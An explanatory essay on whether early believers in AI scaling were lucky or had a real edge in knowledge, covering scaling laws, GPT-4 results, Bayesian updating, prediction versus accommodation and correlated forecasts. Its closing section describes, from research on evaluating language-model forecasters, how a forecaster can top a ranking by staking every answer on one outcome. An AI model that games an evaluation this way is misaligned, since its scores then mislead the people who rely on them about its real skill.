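# Was the success of the AI scaling bet luck or a real edge in knowledge?

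## What the scaling bet was and who is credited with winning it

The scaling bet was that neural networks would keep becoming much more capable if developers made them bigger and trained them with more data and computing power. Neural networks are the programs behind modern AI, and they learn from examples by adjusting many internal values called parameters. A small group of researchers and writers publicly backed the bet from about 2017, when most of their colleagues did not, and some of them staked careers and money on it. Sceptics expected scaling to stall or to fall well short of general ability. The language models that OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released between 2019 and 2023, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, improved much as the backers had predicted, and those backers now have a large audience for their new forecasts.

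### Compute, pretraining, loss and scaling laws

Pretraining is the first stage in training a language model. The model learns from a very large collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. GPT-2's collection was 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer for each prediction is the token that actually comes next.

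Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss at that step is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over a long test text. A probability of one in ten for the right token gives a loss of 2.3, one in two gives 0.69, and a probability of one gives zero.

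Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the cost of training at about six operations per parameter for every token. They then trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and fitted formulas for how loss falls as compute, data or model size grows. Such a formula is a scaling law. The one for compute, provided the model is the right size and does not run short of data, is roughly

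L(C) ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C the compute and C₀ a constant that depends on details such as how the researchers cut the text into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, about a million.

That is an expensive way to make progress. The regularity of the relation impressed people. It held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the shape of the network (deep and narrow, or shallow and wide) hardly mattered within broad limits. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the top of their range, though they noted that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero. Many later formulas therefore include a minimum loss that no amount of compute can remove. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory,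 treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because the slope differs between experimental settings, and a correction in 2022 changed the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data.

### From the "Big Blob of Compute" to GPT-4

Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now chief executive of its rival Anthropic, wrote an early version of the bet in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it in 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He dated it to 2017 but also remembered that GPT-1 had just come out, which happened in 2018, so the date may be a year off. He recalled that the document listed seven things that matter: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the data's quality and breadth, the length of training, a training objective that can scale with these, and two techniques for keeping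 the calculations stable. It held that clever new methods mattered little by comparison. The hypothesis covered robotics and game-playing as well as language.

Amodei had an ally in Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei recalled that one of the first things Sutskever told him was that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that the patterns he had seen in speech recognition were general, and that a network with good data and enough room would learn once researchers removed the obstacles.

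GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1. It set records on several language benchmarks without any training specific to them, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI said in its announcement that performance on tasks such as translation and summarisation should rise further with more compute and data. But Amodei told Patel that when he first saw the scaling in 2019 he gave it even odds, which he thought was still far more than anyone else would have given.

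The scaling laws came out in January 2020 and GPT-3 in May. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reasoned that loss followed a smooth trend with scale and correlated with performance on many tasks, so it was plausible that the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt would also grow with scale. To test this, they built a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times larger than any earlier model of its type. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several, which was the best result then known for a system working without reference material. It remained weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another and at some kinds of reading comprehension.

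Gwern Branwen, writing from outside the AI laboratories, gave the fullest statement of the bet in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He argued that intelligence amounts to simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a scale nobody had yet reached. He also explained why small cuts in loss might matter so much. A model first lowers its loss easily, by learning which letters are common, which words exist, and then which words tend to appear together. The remaining errors are in cases where prediction requires knowledge or reasoning, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer or whether a character in a story is still alive. These cases are rare, so getting them right barely changes the average loss. Gwern estimated that mastering "he" and "she" lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. On this view, an 11% cut in loss can reflect a large gain in ability,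 and a model that predicted text as well as people do would have had to learn most of what people know. Gwern admitted that this argument had never convinced him before, because plenty of methods solve everything in theory but need impossibly powerful computers in practice.

Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations and a few million dollars, which Google could easily have afforded. Gwern thought Google's labs lacked belief in scaling, and that OpenAI was betting, as startups do, on a truth its richer rivals did not accept. He quoted Sutskever as saying that once data and compute existed, conviction was still needed.

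By Gwern's account, the paper met little interest from researchers, some of it derisive. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he wrote that researchers were disappointed at first, but within six months were explaining how they had predicted it all along. Gwern is a partisan of scaling, and the reception was more mixed than he suggests. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion about GPT-3, participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scale, and several expected the trend to continue. But he was right that few researchers believed in scaling. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of specialists in language processing conducted that May and June, found that they greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues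 believed scaling could solve real-world problems.

By then some of the OpenAI group had staked their careers on scaling. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company because they all believed in scaling and thought that making models safe would take something more. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

### Three claims in one bet

People who say that the believers won tend to run together three claims, and GPT-4 did not settle them equally.

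The narrowest is the loss claim, that loss will keep falling smoothly as compute grows. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI tested it by fitting a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a body of company code that was not in the training data. The prediction was accurate, and extrapolating that far before the result was known is a very strong test of a forecast.

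The abilities claim is that useful skills will follow as loss falls, and broadly they did. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, against 70.0% for its predecessor GPT-3.5. On a set of short programming problems, the score rose from 48.1% to 67.0%. OpenAI also reported a rise from the bottom tenth of candidates to the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. That overstated GPT-4's rank. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez that put it at the 68th percentile of July candidates and the 45th among qualified attorneys. The improvement was still large, and OpenAI attributed the exam results mainly to pretraining, since later tuning on human feedback made no difference on average to the multiple-choice scores. But the gains were uneven. GPT-4 stayed below the 5th percentile in competitive programming and got the same poor grade in English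 literature as GPT-3.5.

Believers in scaling knew that more skills were coming but could not say which ones, or when. OpenAI did use much smaller models to predict GPT-4's pass rate on most of the programming problems, after setting aside the 15 hardest, but its prediction for the easiest group was somewhat off. It acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. In his 2023 conversation with Patel, Amodei compared the problem to predicting the weather, where averages are predictable but a particular day is not. Gwern knew of nobody who had correctly named the specific abilities of GPT-2 or GPT-3 beforehand.

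Most people care about the general-AI claim, which is that scaling will soon produce general, human-level AI. GPT-4 did not establish it. OpenAI called the model less capable than people in many real-world situations and noted that it made up facts and did not learn from experience. In an earlier interview, Patel asked Sutskever what would explain a disappointing outcome. Sutskever picked reliability, though he did not expect the outcome to be disappointing.

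Models have since far surpassed GPT-4, and the argument has changed as they have improved. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports that OpenAI's chief executive pointed to a mathematical conjecture that one of the company's models disproved, but granted that models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks requiring judgement. Even believers in scaling disagree about what it will achieve. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that he was 90% confident of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Sutskever expects scaling to keep delivering improvements but still leave out "something important", as The Decoder (2025) reported.

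### The sceptics and the prophets

In the same Stanford talk, Altman complained that a generation of researchers had been too confident about what scaling could not do. His complaint applies to some sceptics more than others.

Many people accepted that bigger models had been better so far but expected diminishing returns soon. Gwern partly shared this view, because results from other companies' models had made him suspect that further scaling would be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. This view was wrong up to GPT-4.

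Others thought essential parts were missing. Gwern attributed a "weak scaling hypothesis" to DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. Under this hypothesis, researchers must first find the right algorithms, roughly one brain function at a time, and can then scale each of them. Many language specialists similarly thought that solving language problems requires linguistic structure and built-in assumptions about the data. Respondents to the survey by Michael and colleagues split almost evenly on this. GPT-4's scores are strong evidence that most language tasks don't need such additions, but weaker evidence about general intelligence.

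Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, calls large language models a dead end. Someone can hold that view and accept every number in the GPT-4 report, because an approach can produce a good deal of value before it stops advancing. A critique in Lawfare made a similar point about charts that rank models alongside schoolchildren. Such charts put both on one axis, which hides how their abilities differ. A model can write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which is beyond most teenagers, but it can also invent court cases for a legal brief, a mistake few of them would make.

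Credit for foresight has gone to a few people. Gwern listed Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Shane Legg and Amodei, and Patel opened his 2023 interview by telling Amodei that he was one of the very few who had seen scaling coming for years. Those credited did not all predict the same thing. Moravec, a roboticist, made a forecast about the price of computers, predicting in 1998 that affordable hardware to rival a human brain would arrive in the 2020s. Sutskever and Amodei bet on how well a particular kind of network would perform with more computing power.

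The people who bet on scaling were right early about something important. How much more should that make us trust their other forecasts, about human-level AI or the pace of social change?

One view is that the success of the scaling bet is strong evidence of a real edge in knowledge. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) quotes Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as arguing that the trendlines were right and that, year after year, sceptics named things deep learning would never do and soon saw it do them. People who read the evidence correctly when most experts misread it probably understand something about AI that the others missed, and that should help them somewhat with the next question too.

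The other answer is that the believers' record should count for much less. They predicted one trend correctly, and many successes on one trend may be little more evidence than a single success, while the forecasts that matter now are about other things. Amodei himself told Patel that his theoretical pictures of what lay ahead had mostly been wrong, and that getting a tenth of it right was enough to put someone well ahead of many people.

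## What would count as luck, and what as an edge

People call a forecaster lucky either because a poor gamble happened to succeed or because the forecaster happened to be where the evidence was easy to see. Only the second kind of luck gives some reason to trust the next forecast, at least while the forecaster still has that access to evidence. Several of the people who bet on scaling did have it, because they worked in the few places where the effects of scaling showed early.

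### Luck in the outcome and luck in position

The philosopher Mylan Engel distinguished two kinds of luck in 1992, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*. In veritic luck, a person's belief is true only by chance, given their evidence. In evidential luck, the person gets the evidence by chance, but given that evidence, it is no accident that their belief is true. In the encyclopedia's example, a bank teller looks up just as a robber's mask slips and sees the face of the bank's president. She knows who robbed the bank, even though she was lucky to see the robber's face.

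A forecast's outcome doesn't prove whether the forecast was well founded. A forecaster has luck in the outcome when the event happens even though little of what they knew supported their confidence. They have luck in position when the evidence did support their confidence, but they came across it by chance. An edge is a lasting advantage in information, interpretation or method that makes someone's forecasts better than other people's by more than chance would explain.

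Suppose a village drills for water on a dry hill, and most people had put the chance of finding any at 5%. The drill strikes water, as five villagers had said it would.

Ada tossed a coin, so she had luck in the outcome. Ben rents a room facing the hill and happened to see water seeping through the grass after a week without rain. He was right to be confident, but he will know no more than his neighbours about the next hill unless he can see that one from his room too. Clara pays for geological surveys that nobody else in the village reads, so she has better information and will keep that advantage for as long as she keeps paying. Dev looked at the same public map as everyone else but noticed a layer of clay that would trap rain. His advantage is better interpretation, which should help him wherever there is clay. Edith has always thought there is water under every hill, so being right about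 this one doesn't show that she can tell which hills have water.

Edith is an awkward case for the definition. In a wet district she will beat her neighbours for years without learning anything about any particular hill, so she counts as having an edge there. But she has it because her prior, the belief she started with, happened to suit the district, and in a dry district the same prior would bankrupt anyone who followed her advice.

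The believers in scaling were probably a mixture. Amodei, like Ben, had evidence that most people lacked. He told Patel that he saw the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 up close, and remembered giving the model a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression on numbers that were new to it. Few people outside OpenAI could have had that experience so early. He may also have interpreted it unusually well, since colleagues who saw the same evidence did not all draw the same conclusion as strongly.

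Gwern had no such window, so he either read the public evidence better than most researchers did or already leaned towards scaling. GPT-3 changed his mind about diminishing returns, which is some evidence against a fixed leaning, whereas Edith never needed to change hers. Because he changed his mind after seeing GPT-3, his 2020 essay is less of a long-range forecast than its reputation suggests.

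### Why one event cannot tell them apart

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters estimate the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing else should say 25%. Someone who has seen the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Someone who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36% (0.6 × 0.6). Someone who has seen an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one also says 0% or 50%, but that answer is unrelated to the actual first toss.

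Now suppose both tosses land heads. The forecaster who saw the first toss had said 50%. The one who overrates heads had said 36%, and the one watching the wrong coin had an even chance of having said 50% as well. All three can look wiser than the sober person who said 25%. They separate only over many rounds, when one averages the squared gap between each forecast and what happened:

| Forecaster | Forecast of two heads | Average squared error (lower is better) |
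|---|---|---|
| Saw the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.188 |
| Overrates heads | 36% | 0.200 |
| Watched an unrelated coin | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

Satopää and colleagues sort these departures from the sober forecast into information, bias and noise. Edith's faith in water is a bias, and Ada's coin is noise. With only one event to go on, they write, telling noise from bias is "difficult, arguably impossible". They also applied the model to a four-year forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored. Training, teamwork and talent-spotting each improved the forecasts there, mainly by reducing noise. Steadiness is therefore a good part of what makes forecasters better, and nobody can judge it from a single bold forecast.

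### What a correct bold call is worth

Even so, a successful bold call is some evidence that a forecaster is reliable, and Bayes' rule shows how much under given assumptions. Suppose 10% of bold forecasters are reliable, and that reliable forecasters are right on 80% of their bold calls while the others are right on 10%. If 1,000 forecasters each make one bold call, 80 of the 100 reliable ones will be right, as will 90 of the other 900. Reliable forecasters make 80 of the 170 correct calls, so one correct call raises the probability that a forecaster is reliable from 10% to 47%.

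The same calculation in odds is quicker to repeat. A correct call is eight times as probable from a reliable forecaster as from an unreliable one, so the likelihood ratio is 8, and

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = (1 : 9) × 8 = 8 : 9

A second success multiplies the odds by 8 again, to 64 to 9, or a probability of 88%. This holds only if the two forecasts are independent, which is doubtful when both are about the same trend.

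The answer moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Share who are reliable | Reliable ones right | Others right | Likelihood ratio | Reliable after one success | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% | 88% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 8 | 7% | 39% |
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% | 80% |
| 10% | 80% | 35% | 2.3 | 20% | 37% |

Nobody has measured these rates for forecasts about AI, and graders disagree even about famous futurists. Ray Kurzweil is widely credited with 86% accuracy on 147 predictions, but Luu disputes this in *Futurist predictions*. The 86% includes 12 predictions that were off by a year or two; without them it is 78%. *The track record of futurists seems fine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that Isaac Asimov was right about half the time and Robert Heinlein closer to 35%, but acknowledges that there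 is no clear benchmark for a good score. The last row of the table uses Heinlein's figure. If ordinary enthusiasts get a third of their bold predictions right, one success is weak evidence of an edge.

A more damaging objection is that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, as Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*. They used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts by professional economists in the Wall Street Journal. People who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme calls, according to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who foresaw high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a jeans manufacturer who could not keep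 up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two preceding periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 forecasters are reliable, but that the reliable ones make a bold call on only 2% of questions and the others on 25%. On a typical question, 2 reliable people and 225 unreliable ones make a bold call, so the chance that someone who makes one is reliable falls from 10% to under 1%. Being right still has a likelihood ratio of 8, but that only raises the chance to about 7%. Denrell even says that two successful bold predictions are still more likely a fluke.

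That is probably too harsh on the believers. An economist risks little by sending a newspaper a wild forecast every quarter, whereas Amodei and his colleagues built companies around scaling, which people can do only a few times. On the other hand, Denrell applies the same argument to entrepreneurs, who often have one hit among many failures, and optimists are more likely to found companies. Looking at all of a person's bold predictions, including the forgotten ones, would settle the question for that person.

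### What a stated probability earns

Scoring calls as simply right or wrong throws information away, since someone who said 51% and someone who said 99% both count as right. The logarithmic score keeps that information. Measured against a rival, a forecaster's advantage in bits is

advantage = log₂(p / q)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened and q is the rival's. An advantage of one bit means that the forecaster gave the actual outcome twice the probability the rival did.

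Amodei recalled in 2026 that he had given scaling even odds in 2019, telling Patel that "this was a 50/50 thing". If we assume that the field put the chance of success at 5%, his forecast scored log₂(0.50 / 0.05) = log₂(10), or 3.3 bits, better than the field's when scaling succeeded. Had scaling failed, his forecast would have scored 0.9 bits worse, because he gave failure 50% and the field gave it 95%.

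The terms were fair even though Amodei stood to gain more than he could lose, because the field considered failure 19 times as probable as success. By the field's probabilities, he should have expected to lose 0.7 bits on average, while by his own he should have expected to gain 1.2. Someone who had put the probability of success at 95% would have gained 4.2 bits and risked losing the same amount. Amodei earned most of that credit by departing from the consensus, without having to be sure, and took less than a quarter of the risk.

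A gain of 3.3 bits is a likelihood ratio of 10. Someone who in 2019 gave Amodei's odds a 10% chance of being right and the field's odds 90% would now be at 10 : 9 in favor of Amodei's, or 53%, close to the 47% in the earlier example. Deferring to Amodei on this evidence would require rather strong starting assumptions.

The 50% figure is also somewhat suspect, because Amodei reported it about seven years later. *I Knew It Would Happen*, by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, tested this kind of memory in the 1970s. Before President Nixon's 1972 trip to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people how likely various outcomes were, and afterwards asked them to recall their answers. According to Bernstein et al. (2016), people who had thought it unlikely that Nixon would meet Chairman Mao later recalled thinking it likely. If Amodei's real estimate in 2019 was 20%, his gain falls to 2 bits. If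 his estimate was 50% but the field's was 20%, it falls to 1.3 bits.

Amodei at least remembers giving it only even odds, which is a modest claim, and his later career fits it. The bigger problem is that he never specified what he meant by "this", and he made the remark while explaining why he expects a "country of geniuses in a data center". GPT-4 settled the matter in his favour if he meant steadily improving language models, but not if he meant something close to human-level AI.

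### Does predicting beat explaining afterwards?

Gwern complained about researchers who explained GPT-3 only after the event, on the assumption that predicting it deserves more credit. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether prediction deserves extra credit. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) also quotes John Maynard Keynes, who called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". In his view, people who predict something usually had good reasons beforehand, and the credit belongs to those reasons, so a lucky guess earns none for having come first.

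Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defends prediction with a thought experiment. Someone watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, reports the results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Most people give that a probability of about one half. Someone else predicts all 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people are then nearly certain that the 100th toss will be heads. The facts about the first 99 tosses are the same in both cases, but the probability of guessing them all correctly is (1/2)^99, about 1.6 in 10^30. It is far more plausible that the second person has some reliable method, however strange that would be.

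Maher thinks scientists reason this way too. Dmitri Mendeleyev's periodic table of 1871 had gaps, and he described three missing elements that should fill them. Chemists were sceptical, but after two of the three had been found, they expected the third. The two discoveries had only increased the number of elements supporting the table from 62 to 64, but according to Maher, they had changed chemists' opinion of Mendeleyev's method.

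He then proves that, given certain assumptions, successful prediction raises the probability that a method is reliable. One assumption, which bears directly on Denrell and Fang's economists, is that reliable methods are at least as likely as random ones to make a prediction. If reliable forecasters mostly keep quiet, the proof does not apply. The believers in scaling also had much weaker evidence of reliability than the person who predicted 99 tosses correctly. One correct toss has a likelihood ratio of only 2, and the successive GPT models were not independent tests.

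The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Marc Lange answered Maher in 2001 by changing the tosses. If they alternate between tails and heads for the first 99, someone who only watched is about as believable on the 100th toss as someone who predicted every toss. So the timing of the predictions was not what mattered in Maher's version. His random-looking list seemed to be what Lange, borrowing from Nelson Goodman, calls an arbitrary conjunction, a set of claims in which confirming one doesn't support the others. A successful predictor gives us reason to think that something connects the tosses after all, whereas anyone can see the pattern in alternating tosses without a predictor.

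The loss curve resembles Lange's alternating coin. Little of the curve was visible in 2017, but by 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had published it, and a newcomer with the paper could extend it about as well as Amodei could. Believing early therefore gives someone no special authority on whether loss will keep falling. The abilities that appear as loss falls are more like the random-looking list. A person who had named them in advance would deserve a great deal of trust, but Gwern knew of no one who had.

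Lange's idea also clarifies what believers and sceptics disagree about. The bet combined predictions that loss would fall, that models would gain useful abilities and, for some believers, that they would reach general intelligence. If predicting text very well requires understanding, as Gwern argued, then that one fact connects all three predictions, and confirming the first two supports the third. A sceptic such as LeCun can treat general intelligence as a separate claim added to the other two.

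*Prediction and accommodation revisited* (John Worrall, 2013) rejects both Maher's account and Lange's. Worrall thinks it matters whether researchers needed the evidence to set the theory's adjustable numbers. Evidence used that way supports the finished formula only if there is independent reason to accept the general idea behind it. By that standard, the small models OpenAI used to fit its curve gave little support to the idea that loss follows such a curve. GPT-4's final loss was a real test because OpenAI did not use it to fit the curve. The credit for that result goes to the scaling law and the people who forecast with it, not to someone who in 2017 merely felt that bigger would be better.

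*The Paradox of Predictivism*, by Barnes, gives the example closest to the case of the believers in scaling. You inherit a fortune and must choose between two financial advisers. Both can explain in detail why prices moved as they did over the past five years, but one gave his explanation before the five years began. Most people would hire him. Barnes argues that successful prediction is evidence of the predictor's general credibility in a way that explaining known facts is not.

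Many philosophers object to treating a scientist's biography as evidence for a theory. They argue that whether a theory is true cannot depend on what its inventor knew or intended. The objection has less force here, because the question of how far to trust Amodei on the next decade is about a person, and most people who ask it lack the means to check his reasoning. For them, his track record is legitimate evidence, though an expert who can examine the arguments directly needs it less.

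The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes one criticism that does apply. Barnes infers that a competent person who endorses a theory early must have had good reasons. The reviewer answers that the person may simply have started with a higher probability for it, as Edith does with water, and that the history of science is full of endorsements made on what now looks like too little evidence. Barnes himself raises another doubt in *Miracle arguments and the demise of strong predictivism* (2009), which is that the successful adviser's account of what moves the market might be false but for some reason keep producing true predictions. That may not matter to a client who only wants next year's prices, as long as the market doesn't change.

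### How much room the question left for skill

A correct call is also weaker evidence of skill when even the best forecaster could hardly have beaten a guess. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sport and 6% on film takings. He doubts that this shows a general limit. Sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams equal, because people wouldn't watch a sport with predictable winners. Geopolitics is more predictable. On the Brier scale, which measures squared error, the markets beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 points for sport, while professional forecasters on the site Metaculus, mostly answering geopolitical questions, beat it by 0.13.

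Alexander's example at the far end is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. He thinks this question might have "almost no aleatoric uncertainty" (chance that no amount of knowledge could remove). A genius who really understood AI could work out whether the scaling laws would keep holding, and one who understood economics could work out how cheap AI labour would affect human work.

If he is right, the scaling bet was a better test of skill than a football match. Suppose an expert calls an even match correctly 55% of the time and a coin flip does so 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so a correct call is almost no evidence of the expert's skill. When the answer already exists and can be discovered, reliable people can be right far more often than others, and ratios like 8 become possible. But this doesn't show that anyone used skill, because a person can still guess correctly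 how a coin has landed under a cup without looking.

The bet also depended on continued funding for larger training runs and a supply of chips. Amodei told Patel that he leaves a 10% chance of being wrong about the next ten years, and that about half of it covers events such as turmoil inside several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. If investors had lost patience in 2020, or a war had cut off the chips, the believers would have lost their bet even if they were right about what larger networks could do.

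## Whether many correct forecasts on one trend amount to one bet

Believers in scaling predicted that models would write better text and code, pass exams and attract investment. All of these forecasts came true, but they may amount to one success counted several times, because they depended on the same conditions. A war that cut off the supply of chips in 2020, for example, would have made almost all of them wrong.

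### One spring under the hill

Suppose that Dev, the villager who noticed the layer of clay, had predicted that the drill would strike water, the new pump would run, the trough would fill and the cattle would stop walking to the river. If all four forecasts come true, he has still won only one bet, because people doubted the last three only because they doubted there was water. Once the drill strikes it, the rest is hardly in question.

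The same argument about scaling has three premises: the believers' successes share a cause, forecasts that share a cause succeed or fail together, and forecasts that succeed or fail together provide little more evidence than one of them alone.

The premise that these forecasts share a cause is mostly true. OpenAI attributed GPT-4's exam results mainly to pretraining, and the same training run produced much of its skill at writing code. Investment followed, but it also depended on ChatGPT, which showed these abilities to people who never read benchmark results.

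The next premise is too strong as it stands, because all the successes may depend on a shared cause that doesn't guarantee any of them. GPT-4's loss fell as OpenAI predicted, but its grade in English literature was the same as GPT-3.5's. The forecasts were therefore related but distinct, and their value as evidence depends on how closely they were related.

### The effective number of bets

We can score each of n forecasts, for example by its squared error, and assume that all the scores have the same variance V (the average squared distance from the expected score) and that every pair has the same correlation r. When r is 0, one score doesn't help predict another, and when r is 1, the scores always rise and fall together.

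The variance of the total is the sum of n variances, each equal to V, and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rV. Dividing by n² turns the total into an average:

variance of the average = V × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the forecasts were independent, the average of k of them would have a variance of V / k. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for k gives the number of independent forecasts that would measure someone's skill as precisely as the n correlated ones do:

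effective number of bets = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 therefore count as 20 / 16.2, or 1.2, independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.3, they count as 3.0. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r from below, so at 0.8 even a thousand correct forecasts count as fewer than 1.25 independent ones.

| Correlation r | 20 forecasts count as | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|
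| 0 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In the earlier reliability calculation, a second independent success raised the chance that a forecaster is reliable from 47% to 88%. If the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, the second success raises that chance only to 51%, because an unreliable forecaster who got the first one right will get the second right 82% of the time.

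Nobody can measure r directly for the believers' forecasts. It is the correlation between their scores across all the ways events might have gone, as seen from 2019. Events went only one way, so each forecast has just one score, which is too few to calculate a correlation. Using a single r is also a simplification, since forecasts about exam results and code are surely more correlated with each other than either is with forecasts about investment.

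### Do benchmark scores move together?

The nearest thing to a measurement of how correlated such forecasts are is the correlation between models' scores on different benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gathered published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found an average correlation of 0.82 across eight benchmarks. The lowest, 0.42, was between a test of common sense and one of competition mathematics. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found an average of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks on a leaderboard captured in July 2026, and every pair was positively correlated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a lower average of 0.56 from an earlier study of 29 models. If forecasts are as correlated as these scores, twenty of them count as 1.2 independent forecasts at a correlation of 0.79, and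 as 1.7 at 0.56.

However, these are correlations between models, and the formula requires correlations between forecasts. Among children aged five to fifteen, height is correlated with arithmetic skill because both increase with age, but a child who is taller than expected for their age isn't necessarily better than expected at arithmetic. Similarly, later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, which Krakauer acknowledges inflates the correlations. To assess the believers' record, we need to know whether the surprises are correlated.

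Zhu comes closer to this by subtracting from each benchmark the part of the score that a model's release date predicts. One general factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance before the subtraction and about 60% after it. Zhu also describes an earlier study in which Kearns removed the effect of scale from a different leaderboard, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A good deal of common movement therefore remains, and at a correlation of 0.48, twenty forecasts count as about 2.0 independent ones.

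The figure may also change with the way developers improve their models. Krakauer's average was 0.90 for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 0.43 for those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. The later figure rests on only four models, too few to be reliable. The ties are also looser outside benchmarks. Forecasters in a survey that the research group Epoch AI analysed came close on most test scores for 2025 but expected only about half the revenue that AI companies reached.

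A scaling believer's twenty correct forecasts about text, code and exams then probably count as between one and three independent ones. Including forecasts about investment and revenue raises the number somewhat, though nobody has good data on how much.

### Staking every answer on one election

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes how a forecaster can rank highly without being good at forecasting. The paper is about AI systems, but the same strategy works for people. For example, before the 2024 US presidential election, a forecaster might be given a set of questions about American politics in 2025. The race is even, and many of the answers depend on who wins. An honest forecaster would estimate each answer under both results and average the two, while one who only wants to come first would pick a winner and answer every question as if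 that candidate had already won.

Suppose the Republicans and Democrats are equally likely to win an election, and each of 100 questions has a 90% chance of resolving yes if the Republicans win and a 10% chance if the Democrats do. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens. A gambler answers 90% to every question. The gambler's average error should be about 0.09 if the Republicans win and about 0.73 if they lose. The gambler is a much worse forecaster, with an expected error of 0.41, but has an even chance of looking nearly three times as good as the honest one. The correlation between the answers is 0.64, so the 100 questions count as fewer than 1.6 independent questions.

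Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a contest to forecast the events of 2022, who admitted, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". He estimated his chance of winning by dividing the probability that a set of answers was right by the number of competitors with similar answers. By that method, the best choice is an unpopular view that might well be true, such as scaling in 2019.

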